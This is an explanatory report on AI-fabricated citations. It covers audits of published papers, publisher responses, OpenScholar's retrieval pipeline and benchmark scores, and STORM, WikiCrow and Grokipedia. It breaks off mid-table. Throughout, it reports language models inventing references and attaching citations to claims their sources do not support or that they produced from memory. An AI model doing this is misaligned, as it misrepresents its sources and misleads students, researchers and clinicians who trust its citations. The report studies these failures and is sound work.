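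The excluded references need not be especially bad to account for the whole difference. They come to about 29 million, or 11.7 per paper. Applied to all 51 references in an average paper, Zhao's rate would give:

0.27% × 51 × 10,000 ≈ 1,380 fabricated references per 10,000 papers

Topaz found 51 of them. The other 1,330 or so would have to be among 117,000 excluded references, making up 1.1% of that group. That rate is plausible, since invented works are most likely to end up there.

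Both teams also preferred to miss a fabricated citation rather than count a real one as fabricated. Topaz's filters discard doubtful cases. The team found that 91% of the references its program flagged were fabricated (precision), but did not measure what share of all fabricated references the program flagged (recall). Zhao and her co-workers accepted loose matches between titles and, in the PubMed Central data, left out references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. Both figures are best read as minimums, with Zhao's closer to the actual extent.

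### Following a reference from a published paper

A rate of 0.27% means about one reference in 370 is fabricated, and even SSRN's 1.91% is about one in 52. Models that recall references from memory fabricate a much larger share, so a student who takes references from published papers is still much less likely to pick up a fabricated one than a student who asks a chatbot without search.

Invented references are hard for students to recognise. Those that Topaz found suited the paper's narrow topic, had the right format and a believable year, and named real researchers. Zhao found that the real people named in fabricated citations had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references, so students have often heard of them. Review articles are a particular concern because they summarise a field and are often where newcomers start. Their rate of fabricated references in Topaz's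 audit was 57% higher than that of other papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* points to a further danger, since doctors' guidelines often rely on such reviews.

A quick search may not show whether a cited work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and her co-workers found a growing number of these that they could not link to any real publication, so they required at least three mentions before accepting one. A student who finds such an entry, with no abstract and no link to a text, can conclude only that someone else cited the same title.

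Fabricated citations in published papers can also mislead systems that retrieve from those papers, and the resulting errors are harder to notice. Suppose a review article states that a treatment works and cites an invented trial. A RAG system retrieves that passage and cites the review. The citation passes a check that the source exists and a check that it supports the sentence, even though the trial never took place. If an index lists the fabricated reference as a separate record, the system may cite the invented work directly. Tay warns that the safeguards in academic search tools, which confirm that each cited work came from the index, depend on the index being free of fake records.

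Future models may also learn from the affected papers. If several authors copy a fabricated title, it is no longer rare in the training text, and a model could reproduce it as confidently as a real one. Agreement between models, which Naser found to be a good sign that a paper exists, would then be weaker evidence. Zhao and her co-workers raise this risk but do not measure it. *Schoolyard Games* may be an early instance. Fabricated citations make up only 0.27% of citations, so most of what a model learns about the literature is still sound.

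### Retract, correct or ban

When Topaz's audit ended in February 2026, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise responded to 98.4% of the affected papers.

Researchers disagree about whether papers with fabricated references should be retracted. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that they should. They reason that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that the threat of retraction would make them check. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on the citation's role in the paper. Topaz takes a similar view and told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough for one or two references that are incidental to the findings. He thinks many of these are honest mistakes by authors who didn't verify a tool's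 output.

The strict rule would require retracting all 2,810 papers. We don't know how many the milder rule would affect, because the audit did not separate references that a conclusion depends on from those mentioned in passing. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" for that reason. He considers inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real papers a bigger problem than invented ones, and one that nobody can yet detect well.

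Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts with suspect references to their authors, and usually rejects them if such references make up more than a small proportion of the total or undermine the paper as a whole. In May 2026, PLOS was considering automatic screening across its journals. It does not treat a fabricated reference alone as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, and it leaves that judgment to the author's institution. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not reply to Retraction Watch in the short time before the audit came out. A limited search found no later announcements from any of these publishers, but their policies may have changed since.

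Topaz and his colleagues recommend that publishers check references automatically before peer review and screen papers they have already published. Checking before review would take little work compared with the editing that follows, and it would have caught many of the problems in *Mastering Machine Learning*.

The preprint server arXiv has gone further than the publishers in penalising authors. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples of such evidence include hallucinated references and a chatbot's own remarks left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's work only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. Tay points out that Dietterich set out the rule in a thread on X and in an interview with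 *Nature*, not on a formal page of arXiv's website. The rule applies whether or not a hallucinated reference matters to the argument, since either way it shows that nobody looked it up.

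## OpenScholar: answers written from a database of 45 million papers

A model that may cite only papers retrieved from a scholarly collection has little opportunity to invent one. The fullest test of this approach is OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions with short, cited literature reviews. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions built it. They first described it in a preprint (Asai, He et al., 2024), and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In the team's tests, OpenScholar cited no invented papers, while GPT-4o without retrieval invented most of the papers it cited. But by the team's own measure, more than half of OpenScholar's citations did not properly support their sentences, and human experts did no better.

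### One question through the pipeline

One of the paper's examples is a question about recent advances in using photonic crystals to strengthen the fluorescence that some biological sensors detect. Photonic crystals are materials whose regular structure controls light.

The work starts before anyone asks the question. The team cut the text of 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and added the paper's title to each block, which made about 234 million passages. A small model called the retriever turned every passage into a vector. (The tests used an older version of the collection, which stops in January 2023.)

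The first search draws on three sources. The retriever converts the question into a vector and fetches the 100 closest passages. A language model reduces the question to keywords, and Semantic Scholar returns the ten most cited papers for each keyword. A web search limited to academic sites adds at most ten more papers. For papers that are not open access, the system gets only the abstract.

This can produce a thousand passages, many of little use. The retriever computed each passage's vector without using the question, so it can only match general topics. A second model, the reranker, takes the question and a passage together as input and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower, so the system does it only for passages the first search found. The system keeps at most three passages from any one paper, gives some weight to the paper's citation count, and passes the best ten to the model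 that writes the answer.

That model drafts an answer in which each citation number points to one of the ten passages. It then writes up to three comments on its draft. For the photonic crystal question, one comment was to add more experimental findings about effects at the crystal's surface. When the model finds that content is missing, as it did here, it also writes a new search query, and the system retrieves more passages before the model revises the draft. The final answer to this question presents the surface effect as a key development.

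In the last step, the same model looks for statements that need a citation but lack a proper one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. This is the weakest part of the design because the model is checking its own work. Also, a citation added to a finished sentence shows only that the model found a passage that looked suitable, not that the sentence came from it.

The team tested the pipeline with GPT-4o writing the answers and with OpenScholar-8B, a small Llama model they trained partly on examples the pipeline had produced. When they prepared those examples, they used a model to compare first drafts with final versions. It rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, because repeated revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

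### How ScholarQABench scores an answer

The team also built a benchmark, ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Of these, 2,759 have no reference answer, so they can be used only to test citations. Experts wrote full answers to another 108, taking 56 minutes on average. For the remaining 100, all in computer science, they listed the points that a good answer should contain. The "208 long-form answers" in the paper's abstract are evidently the 108 answers and these 100 lists.

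The lists are the basis of the correctness score. One question was how to protect software against flaws in third-party libraries. An essential point was to discuss good practice, such as using reliable sources and monitoring updates, while naming some well-known libraries was optional. A version of GPT-4o scored each point from 0 to 1, and essential points counted double. If E is the total for m essential points, N is the total for n optional points and G is a score for general qualities, the description amounts to:

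correctness = 0.4 · G + 0.6 · (2E + N) / (2m + n)

The general qualities are length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts. "Correctness" therefore mostly measures whether an answer covers the expected points and looks like a literature review. A false sentence lowers the score only if it affects one of those points or the general impression. Asai and her co-workers acknowledge that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score badly even when they do well on everything else, which puts a model without retrieval at a disadvantage.

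Two other measures deal with support:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence and are needed there / all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a citation

Suppose an answer has four sentences that need citations and five citations in all. If three of the citations are sound and two of the sentences have full support, precision is 60% and recall is 50%. The team combines the two into a single score, F1:

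F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is about 55%. A small model trained for this task checks whether a passage supports a sentence. Even a perfect score would show only that the answer agrees with the passages it cites, which may be wrong. Definitions also vary between benchmarks. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the successor to the computer science questions counts a citation towards precision even if it only partly supports its claim.

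### What retrieval changed

The clearest comparison tests the same model with no passages, with the best passages supplied in a single step, and with the full pipeline. The first four rows use the computer science questions, and the last two use yes-or-no questions from older biomedical tests.

| Test and model | From memory | With passages | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
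| Correctness, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1* |
| Citation F1, GPT-4o | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |
| Citation F1, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 26.1 | 47.9* |
| PubMedQA accuracy, GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| SciFact accuracy, GPT-4o | 77.8% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

\* With the specially trained version, OpenScholar-8B.

According to the *Nature* abstract, reproduced by Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, OpenScholar-8B scored 6.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on correctness and 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2, the system behind WikiCrow's encyclopedia articles. PaperQA2 scored 45.6. OpenScholar-8B and PaperQA2 were level on citations, at 47.9 and 48.0. Asai's team had to supply PaperQA2 with papers themselves and could use only free ones, so PaperQA2 might have done better with its usual sources.

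The two biomedical tests are better evidence of factual accuracy because their answers are either right or wrong. On PubMedQA, retrieval cut GPT-4o's error rate from about 34% to 25%. On SciFact, the gain from passages alone was only 1.5 points. PubMedQA's questions come from abstracts in PubMed, so a search may sometimes find the abstract a question is based on. That would seldom happen with a teacher's question.

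The effect on fabricated citations was far larger. When GPT-4o answered without retrieval, 78.7% of the papers it listed in computer science and 94.8% of those in biomedicine did not exist, though the abstract gives the range as 78–90%. OpenScholar's rate was zero in both fields, as expected from its design.

GPT-4o's rates are much higher than the 6 to 29% that Linardon and colleagues found for the same model on mental health topics. The questions here were narrower, and a real paper with a garbled title may have been counted as nonexistent. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a much lower rate for a newer model, which fabricated 7.13% of 2,736 orthopaedic references. Only 49% of the references were correct in every detail. ChatGPT can search the web, so these results may not reflect the model's memory alone.

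The claim that OpenScholar's citations are as accurate as those of experts needs more care. On the 108 questions with expert answers, the scores were:

| Author of the answers | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The true figures are probably higher for everyone, because the check treats each sentence separately, while writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences, as Asai and her colleagues point out. Specialists who spent an hour on an answer probably didn't leave most of their sentences unsupported. Equal scores also don't show equal reliability, since an expert may lose points for where a citation is placed, while a model may lose them for claiming something its source doesn't support. People would have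 to read the passages to tell which had happened.

### What each stage adds

The team removed one stage at a time and repeated the computer science test. Each cell gives correctness and then citation F1.

| Version | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3 / 47.9 | 57.7 / 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 49.6 / 28.2 | 52.4 / 22.9 |
| Without feedback | 51.1 / 50.2 | 55.1 / 31.0 |
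| Without the final citation check | 49.3 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 30.6 |
| Without special training | 49.4 / 42.3 | – |

Reranking matters most. Without it, OpenScholar-8B's citation score fell by about 20 points, but its answers covered nearly as many of the expected points, so a correctness score alone would hardly have revealed the problem. A model given ten loosely related passages can still write a reasonable answer, partly from memory, but it will have nothing suitable to cite.

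Feedback improved GPT-4o's answers but not the small model's, whose citation score was slightly better without it. The final check helped both models, but it helped GPT-4o more. So a model can catch some of its own citation errors if it is strong enough to benefit from reviewing its answer.

Supplying more passages instead helps only up to a limit. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B improved with ten passages rather than five, but beyond ten both of its scores fell, with citation F1 dropping as low as 10. The specially trained version could handle 20. Current models can process far longer inputs, so this limit probably matters less now.

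### What the experts preferred

Sixteen scientists, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, compared model answers with the 108 expert answers. They preferred the model's answer in 51% of comparisons for OpenScholar-8B, 70% for OpenScholar with GPT-4o, and 32% for GPT-4o alone. Twelve of them had also written answers for the benchmark, but nobody judged a question they had answered.

OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the experts'. In the preprint, its two versions averaged 579 and 716 words, against 290 for the experts. For the *Nature* version, Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives averages of 706 and 1,447 words, against 424. To test whether length explained the preference, the team had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers it had written for OpenScholar to about 333 words. Experts still preferred the shortened answers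 to the human-written ones, or called a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

Length alone therefore explains little of the judges' preference, but a summary of a long answer can still mention more studies than an expert found in an hour. In the 59 written explanations that the team analysed, judges gave coverage as a reason in 29% and citations in only 9%. One judge preferred OpenScholar's answer on how to cool levitated nanoparticles because it had more detail, but noted that it cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques.

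A more worrying example concerns whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, the layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. OpenScholar with GPT-4o answered that alginate capsules 100 to 200 micrometres wide can get past the barrier, and that their strength helps them survive the crossing. The brain's capillaries are less than 10 micrometres wide, so these capsules could not enter them. OpenScholar cited a real paper on using the capsules to deliver gene products to the brains of rodents, but researchers normally implant capsules of this kind, which avoids the barrier. The judge gave the answer five out of five for both relevance and coverage, and preferred it to the human-written answer.

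Judges spent about five minutes on each comparison and were not instructed to check the facts. Asai and her colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to factual or citation accuracy. The 51% and 70% are evidence that the answers are useful to researchers, who can look things up, but not that they are safe to give to students.

### How far the result reaches

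Asai and her co-workers report that OpenScholar sometimes misses the most important papers on a topic, and that its answers, especially those by the 8B version, can contain false or unsupported statements. They don't claim that it can replace human reviewers. They also warn that the lists of expected points often include general background, which language models are good at producing even when they don't answer the question.

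If the main studies on a topic are behind a paywall, OpenScholar has at best their abstracts and may rely on less important papers that are free. The benchmark also has no questions from the social sciences or the humanities, where much of the literature is in books, so a history teacher can't infer much from its results in computer science and biomedicine.

The study also didn't test anything as long as a textbook chapter, which would need many separate searches. Retrieval might still help with each section, but these results can't show whether the sections would be consistent with one another.

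The most obvious limitation is the age of the models, since the baseline was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, calls it a deprecated model that nobody uses any more and notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were not tested. In his experience, recent models invent far fewer citations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have successors, and AI companies have added similar retrieval to their own products, which can write reports from web searches.

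### Newer models with scholarly retrieval

GPT-5.5 still invents some citations when it answers without retrieval, and retrieval from scholarly papers prevents this. For *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) built an index of 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers, each stored with a DOI and a quotation from the source. They tested GPT-5.5 on 30 questions that required several papers to answer. Without retrieval, 88.3% of the DOIs it cited existed, and in one answer about catalysts that convert carbon dioxide, 6 of 14 did not. With the index, all the DOIs it cited existed, and the share of cited papers that were on topic rose from 65.8% to 86.6%.

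The benefit is therefore much smaller than it was for GPT-4o, but one invented reference in every eight or nine is still far too many for teaching material. The index's developers ran the test themselves, and they did not measure whether the answers were true.

It is less certain whether retrieval makes a strong model's answers more accurate. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 expert questions about nuclear fusion driven by lasers and similar devices. Retrieval raised a smaller model's score but gave one of the most capable models available no statistically significant improvement. About half the questions required a calculation or a derivation, and a passage from a paper is often little help with these. A strong model may also already know most of what the passages contain.

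The design of the pipeline still makes a difference with newer models. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar laid the groundwork for the report-writing tool in Asta, the Allen Institute's research assistant. In *AstaBench* (2025), that tool scored 85.9 with GPT-5 on the successor to the computer science questions, while a general-purpose agent with GPT-5 and search tools scored 79.8. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, the tool scored 78.5, about the same as the GPT-5 agent, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The score averages coverage, relevance, citation precision and citation recall, so, like OpenScholar's score, it measures truth only indirectly.

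Stronger models may be worse at keeping to their sources. For the LongEval competition, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) compared systems on 47 scientific questions, each supplied with ten documents, some irrelevant. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the answers into claims and checked them against the documents.

| System | Cited documents that were relevant | Claims supported by any of the ten | Claims supported by the cited documents |
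|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B with extra checks | 69% | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 90% | 56% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 100% | 55% | 53% |

The two strongest models were the best at choosing which documents to cite, but nearly half of what they wrote was not in any of the ten documents supplied. Michaels and Johnson conclude that these models identified the right papers and then answered mostly from memory. A further 14% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers were supported by the supplied documents, but not by the ones it cited.

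An unsupported claim may still be true, because a model with good knowledge of a subject can add accurate background. The models had to write a synthesis but did not have to keep strictly to the text. Gemma also had an easier task, since it received selected passages while the other two got the full documents. All the verdicts came from one model that nobody had calibrated against human judges. The extra checks, which removed weak passages before writing and weak citations afterwards, produced no statistically significant improvement. Every system received documents, so the study cannot isolate the effect of retrieval itself.

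*Cited but Unused* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models add citations to statements they make from memory. The researchers changed a value in every retrieved passage that contained it, so a model that gave the original value must have remembered it. By this test, the four largest of six small open models made 8–20% of their claims from memory. They added citations to 89–100% of those claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. A reader who followed one of these citations would find a different value in the passage.

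## Encyclopedia articles written from retrieved sources: STORM, WikiCrow and Grokipedia

A single search rarely finds everything an encyclopedia article needs, because the article covers many aspects of its subject. In 2024 two groups of researchers built systems that run many searches for each article. STORM writes from web pages, and WikiCrow writes from scientific papers. Both used models that are now obsolete, but experts read the articles closely enough to show which errors remain when a model writes from retrieved sources. Grokipedia, which is far larger, launched in October 2025 with almost 900,000 articles, and its makers have disclosed much less about how it works.

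### STORM's simulated interviews

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built STORM at Stanford University with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and introduced it in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. They had found that a model prompted for questions about a topic mostly produces ones about what happened, when and where, and the answers contain only basic facts. To get better questions, STORM uses the model to generate both sides of an interview.

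The model first lists related topics, and a program fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to invent five writers with different interests, and the system adds a sixth who covers the basic facts. For an article on the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, a writer with an event planner's interests might ask about transport and the budget.

Each writer then questions a topic expert, whom the model also plays. The expert breaks the question into search queries, a filter removes websites that don't meet Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources, and the expert answers from the rest. The writer reads the answer before asking the next question. With six interviews of up to five questions each, STORM collected an average of 100 different sources per article. The average fell to 54 when the writers weren't given different interests, and to 40 when the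 model had to write all its questions in advance.

Next, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the interviews. For each section, a program selects the collected sources that best match the headings, and the model writes the section from them with citations. The model then removes repetition from the whole article, since it wrote the sections separately, and adds an introduction.

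Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 topics whose Wikipedia articles were written or heavily edited after the models' training data ended. They removed each topic's Wikipedia article from the search results but left other Wikipedia pages in. They also had GPT-4 write the same articles using simpler methods, including one without any search. They then measured how many of the people, places and other names in the human-written article each version mentioned.

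| How GPT-4 wrote the article | Names covered |
|---|---|
| From memory | 5.1% |
| After one search on the topic | 7.6% |
| With a further search for each section | 12.6% |
| With STORM | 14.1% |

Retrieval nearly tripled the coverage, and more than half of the gain came from searching section by section. The test compares one model with and without sources, but it doesn't measure whether the statements were true. The topics were also recent, which put the model without sources at a disadvantage it wouldn't have on a topic like photosynthesis.

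### Links that no source makes

Mistral 7B, a small model, checked STORM's citations and scored them at 84.8% for recall and 85.2% for precision. These scores don't show that STORM cites better than OpenScholar, whose scores were about half as high, because a different model judged OpenScholar's citations, and its sources were research papers instead of web pages.

One of the researchers read every sentence that Mistral had rejected in ten articles. Some were supported after all, but others had real faults. One article claimed that religion had always been the paramount aspect of life in Lahaina, Hawaii, but the source discusses religion in Hawaiian life without mentioning Lahaina. Another gave June 2020 as the completion date of the Crimean Bridge, although according to its source, passenger trains were crossing in December 2019 and freight trains from the end of June 2020. An article on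 LK-99, a supposed superconductor, cited a guide to a video game's graphics settings.

The most common faults were like the one about Lahaina, where the model connected pieces of information that its sources do not connect. The researcher looked only at sentences that Mistral rejected, so there may be more such faults among those it accepted.

Ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits, noticed the same problem when they compared 20 of STORM's articles with articles from the simpler system that searched for each section. They preferred STORM's in 26 of 40 judgements and rated them as better organised (4.00 against 3.25 on a seven-point scale), but they rated the two almost equally for verifiability (3.80 against 3.85). When editors preferred the simpler system, they usually gave STORM the lower score for verifiability. Their comments described speculation and unverifiable connections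 between facts, and STORM had more facts to connect wrongly because it drew on more sources.

Unsupported links between facts are hard to catch. Suppose one source reports that a town built a harbour in 1901, and another that its population had doubled by 1910. If a model writes that the harbour caused the growth, both facts are still true and both citations lead to real pages. A claim-level check that splits the sentence into those two facts will pass both and may not test the causal link. In a history lesson, that link is often what students are supposed to learn.

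Seven of the ten editors also thought the articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", a tone that came from the retrieved web pages. They considered the human-written articles more informative. Still, all ten agreed that STORM would help them prepare to write, a use in which an experienced editor checks the output.

### WikiCrow's gene articles

WikiCrow used only scientific papers as sources and covered only human genes. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues built it at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and described it in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). WikiCrow runs on PaperQA2, which Asai's team later compared with OpenScholar.

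In PaperQA2, a model decides which of several tools to use next. One tool turns the request into keywords and fetches about a dozen papers. Another splits the papers into passages and ranks them by similarity to the question. For each of the top passages (25 in WikiCrow's case), a model writes a short summary of what is relevant to the question and scores its relevance out of ten. If the system doesn't find enough relevant material, it searches again. It can also look through the reference lists of papers that score eight or more, and through later papers that cite them.

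The model that writes the answer is given the best summaries rather than the original passages. This lets it draw on much more text, but a mistake in a summary will carry over into the answer. In tests on questions about biology papers, summaries written by a strong model improved accuracy, but with summaries written by GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, accuracy was lower than with none.

PaperQA2's instructions also let it decline to answer. On 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers, it declined about 22% of the time and was right on 85.2% of the questions it did answer. Biologists who had internet access and about a week to work were right on 73.8% of the questions they answered. Both got about the same share of all the questions right (66.0% for PaperQA2 and 67.7% for the biologists), but PaperQA2 gave fewer wrong answers.

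WikiCrow writes an article about a gene by querying PaperQA2 separately about the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and then having a model write an overview. The average article was 1,219 words long, took about eight minutes to produce and cost $4.48.

Skarlinski and colleagues generated articles on 240 genes for which Wikipedia had more than a stub. They took 375 statements from the two sets of articles, shuffled them and gave them to experts who didn't know where each came from. After leaving out some statements as invalid, they had these results:

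| | WikiCrow (171 statements) | Wikipedia (169 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Citation precision | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The researchers then sorted the unsupported statements themselves. Twelve of the 23 in WikiCrow's articles and 26 of the 42 in Wikipedia's contradicted their sources, went beyond them or had no basis in them. Most of the others had the wrong citation or one that was too broad, such as a link to the front page of a database.

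The system's own makers ran the test, but the blinding makes it stronger evidence than most comparisons of this kind. The test measures whether sources support the statements, not whether the statements are true, although the paper calls the first row "accuracy". The result also applies only to gene articles, which probably have few editors with the knowledge to improve them, so it gives little reason to expect the same advantage on a subject like the French Revolution.

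PaperQA2's citation score was only 48.0 in the OpenScholar tests, compared with 86 here. A model checked every sentence in those tests, while here experts read selected statements, so the scores mean little unless the reader knows how each was measured.

The papers themselves often disagree. Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 look for contradictions of the claims in 93 biology papers, and it found an average of 2.34 per paper. Experts agreed with 70% of those they checked. A 2010 paper linked the protein LEF1 to longer survival in colorectal cancer, and a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival. An article that cites either paper alone will pass a citation check.

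Skarlinski and colleagues expected GPT-4 to make many more errors without retrieval, but they didn't test this by having it write gene articles from memory.

### How Grokipedia gets its text

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, with 885,279 articles in English. Musk described its goal as "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". He considers Wikipedia biased, and the day after the launch he predicted that Grokipedia would surpass it "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

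*Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes a podcast interview in which Musk outlined the method. Musk said his team told the chatbot Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grok was to research the rest of the internet, correct mistakes and supply more context. Many Grokipedia articles are labelled as fact-checked by Grok.

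xAI has not published Grok's instructions or explained how the model finds and selects sources. A language model writes and checks the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but not make them, and *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model also decides whether to accept each suggestion.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of the launch version of Grokipedia and compared it with Wikipedia passage by passage, using vectors. (Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation but did this study independently.) They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Those articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on the Mejia Thermal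 Power Station in India that repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Such copying carries over whatever is right or wrong in the original.

Grokipedia departs further from Wikipedia in its most prominent articles. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles. The pairs fell into two groups, one with nearly identical texts and the other with very different ones. A later version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of the articles.

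This doesn't conflict with the 56% that are adaptations, because Grok rewrote some kinds of pages more often than others. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent editor disputes. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it rewrote Wikipedia's best articles more often than its short, unfinished ones. So Grok changed many of the pages that volunteers had already checked the most.

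### More citations or fewer?

Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia has about twice as many citations as Wikipedia, but Yasseri and Mohammadi report that it has far fewer. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most revised articles and also found fewer citations in Grokipedia.

Part of the disagreement comes from the unit. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted citations, while Yasseri and Mohammadi measured citations per 1,000 words. The two are related by the length of the article:

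citations per article = citations per 1,000 words × length in thousands of words

A very long article can therefore have more citations than a short one and still leave more of its sentences without any. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grokipedia was lower on both measures in the sample from September 2026.

| Articles compared | Citations per article (Grokipedia / Wikipedia) | Citations per 1,000 words (Grokipedia / Wikipedia) |
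|---|---|---|
| Nearly all, October 2025 | about 50 / 25 | not reported |
| 17,790 of the most edited, November 2025 | about 159 / 220 | 20.8 / 35.0 |
| 1,000 of the most revised, September 2026 | 257.5 / 336.7 | 21.8 / 34.0 |

The figures marked "about" are estimates. For the first row, Triedman and Mantzarlis report that 445 citations were roughly one in 100,000, which implies about 44.5 million citations in 883,858 articles. For the second, the count comes from applying the formula above to the average density and length.

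The choice of articles is the other part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues traced the histories of 100 articles and found that Wikipedia's volunteers add references gradually. A page with thousands of edits may have hundreds of references, while an ordinary one has perhaps 25. Grok cites at a much steadier rate. In the sample from September 2026, each additional 1,000 words came with about 21 more citations. Grok's articles therefore tend to have more citations than Wikipedia's ordinary pages, which are often several times shorter, and fewer than its most heavily edited ones.

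### Where the citations lead

The reliability of the sources matters more than the number of citations. Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate frequently discussed sources. Sources that the editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's. Generally unreliable sources made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. The list leaves most sources unrated and reflects the judgement of the community that Musk objects to, but independent ratings of news sites gave a similar result. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia's versions of the same articles cited neither.

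Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 1,050 of Grokipedia's citations link to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X. One is cited for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. A user had asked Grok to find damaging information about him, and Grok ended its answer by calling the results "some solid, some speculative". The article repeats one of the claims without that warning. The cited page does support the sentence, but it is only more output from the same chatbot.

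The studies also seem to disagree about academic sources. Among the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cites most, Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic ones for Grokipedia and two for Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had a model classify each citation by the work it names, and found that about 10% of Grokipedia's citations were to academic works, compared with about 27% of Wikipedia's. The gap was smaller in science and technology, at 25% for Grokipedia and 35% for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors cite many scholarly books, often through Google Books or the Internet Archive, which aren't counted as academic websites. Classifying citations by work is therefore the better guide to what an article relies on, although Mehdizadeh and colleagues covered only heavily revised pages.

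None of these studies tested whether the cited works support the statements, but Tuquero did so for a handful of articles. In the one on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok had copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father died in May 2021. The citation leads to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. Tuquero doesn't dispute the death, so the statement may be true, but a ranking from four years earlier can't support it. A program could have rejected the citation by comparing the dates.

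The article on the military term "culminating point" contained an altered citation, which gave the wrong chapter of a book by Carl von Clausewitz. The article on Monday matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but dropped all 22 of its references, so readers could trace the statements only by going back to Wikipedia.

These examples show that such faults occur but not how often, because Tuquero doesn't report how many articles PolitiFact examined or how it chose them. PolitiFact also withdrew one example, a supposed error about the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented, because Grokipedia turned out to be right.

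### GPT-5-mini's memory against Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski fact-checked Grokipedia using the same method as for LLMpedia, their encyclopedia that a language model wrote without retrieval. They took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited subjects that Grokipedia also covers and had GPT-5-mini write an article on each, again without retrieval. They checked the Grokipedia and GPT-5-mini articles first against Wikipedia and then against other websites.

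| | GPT-5-mini from memory | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
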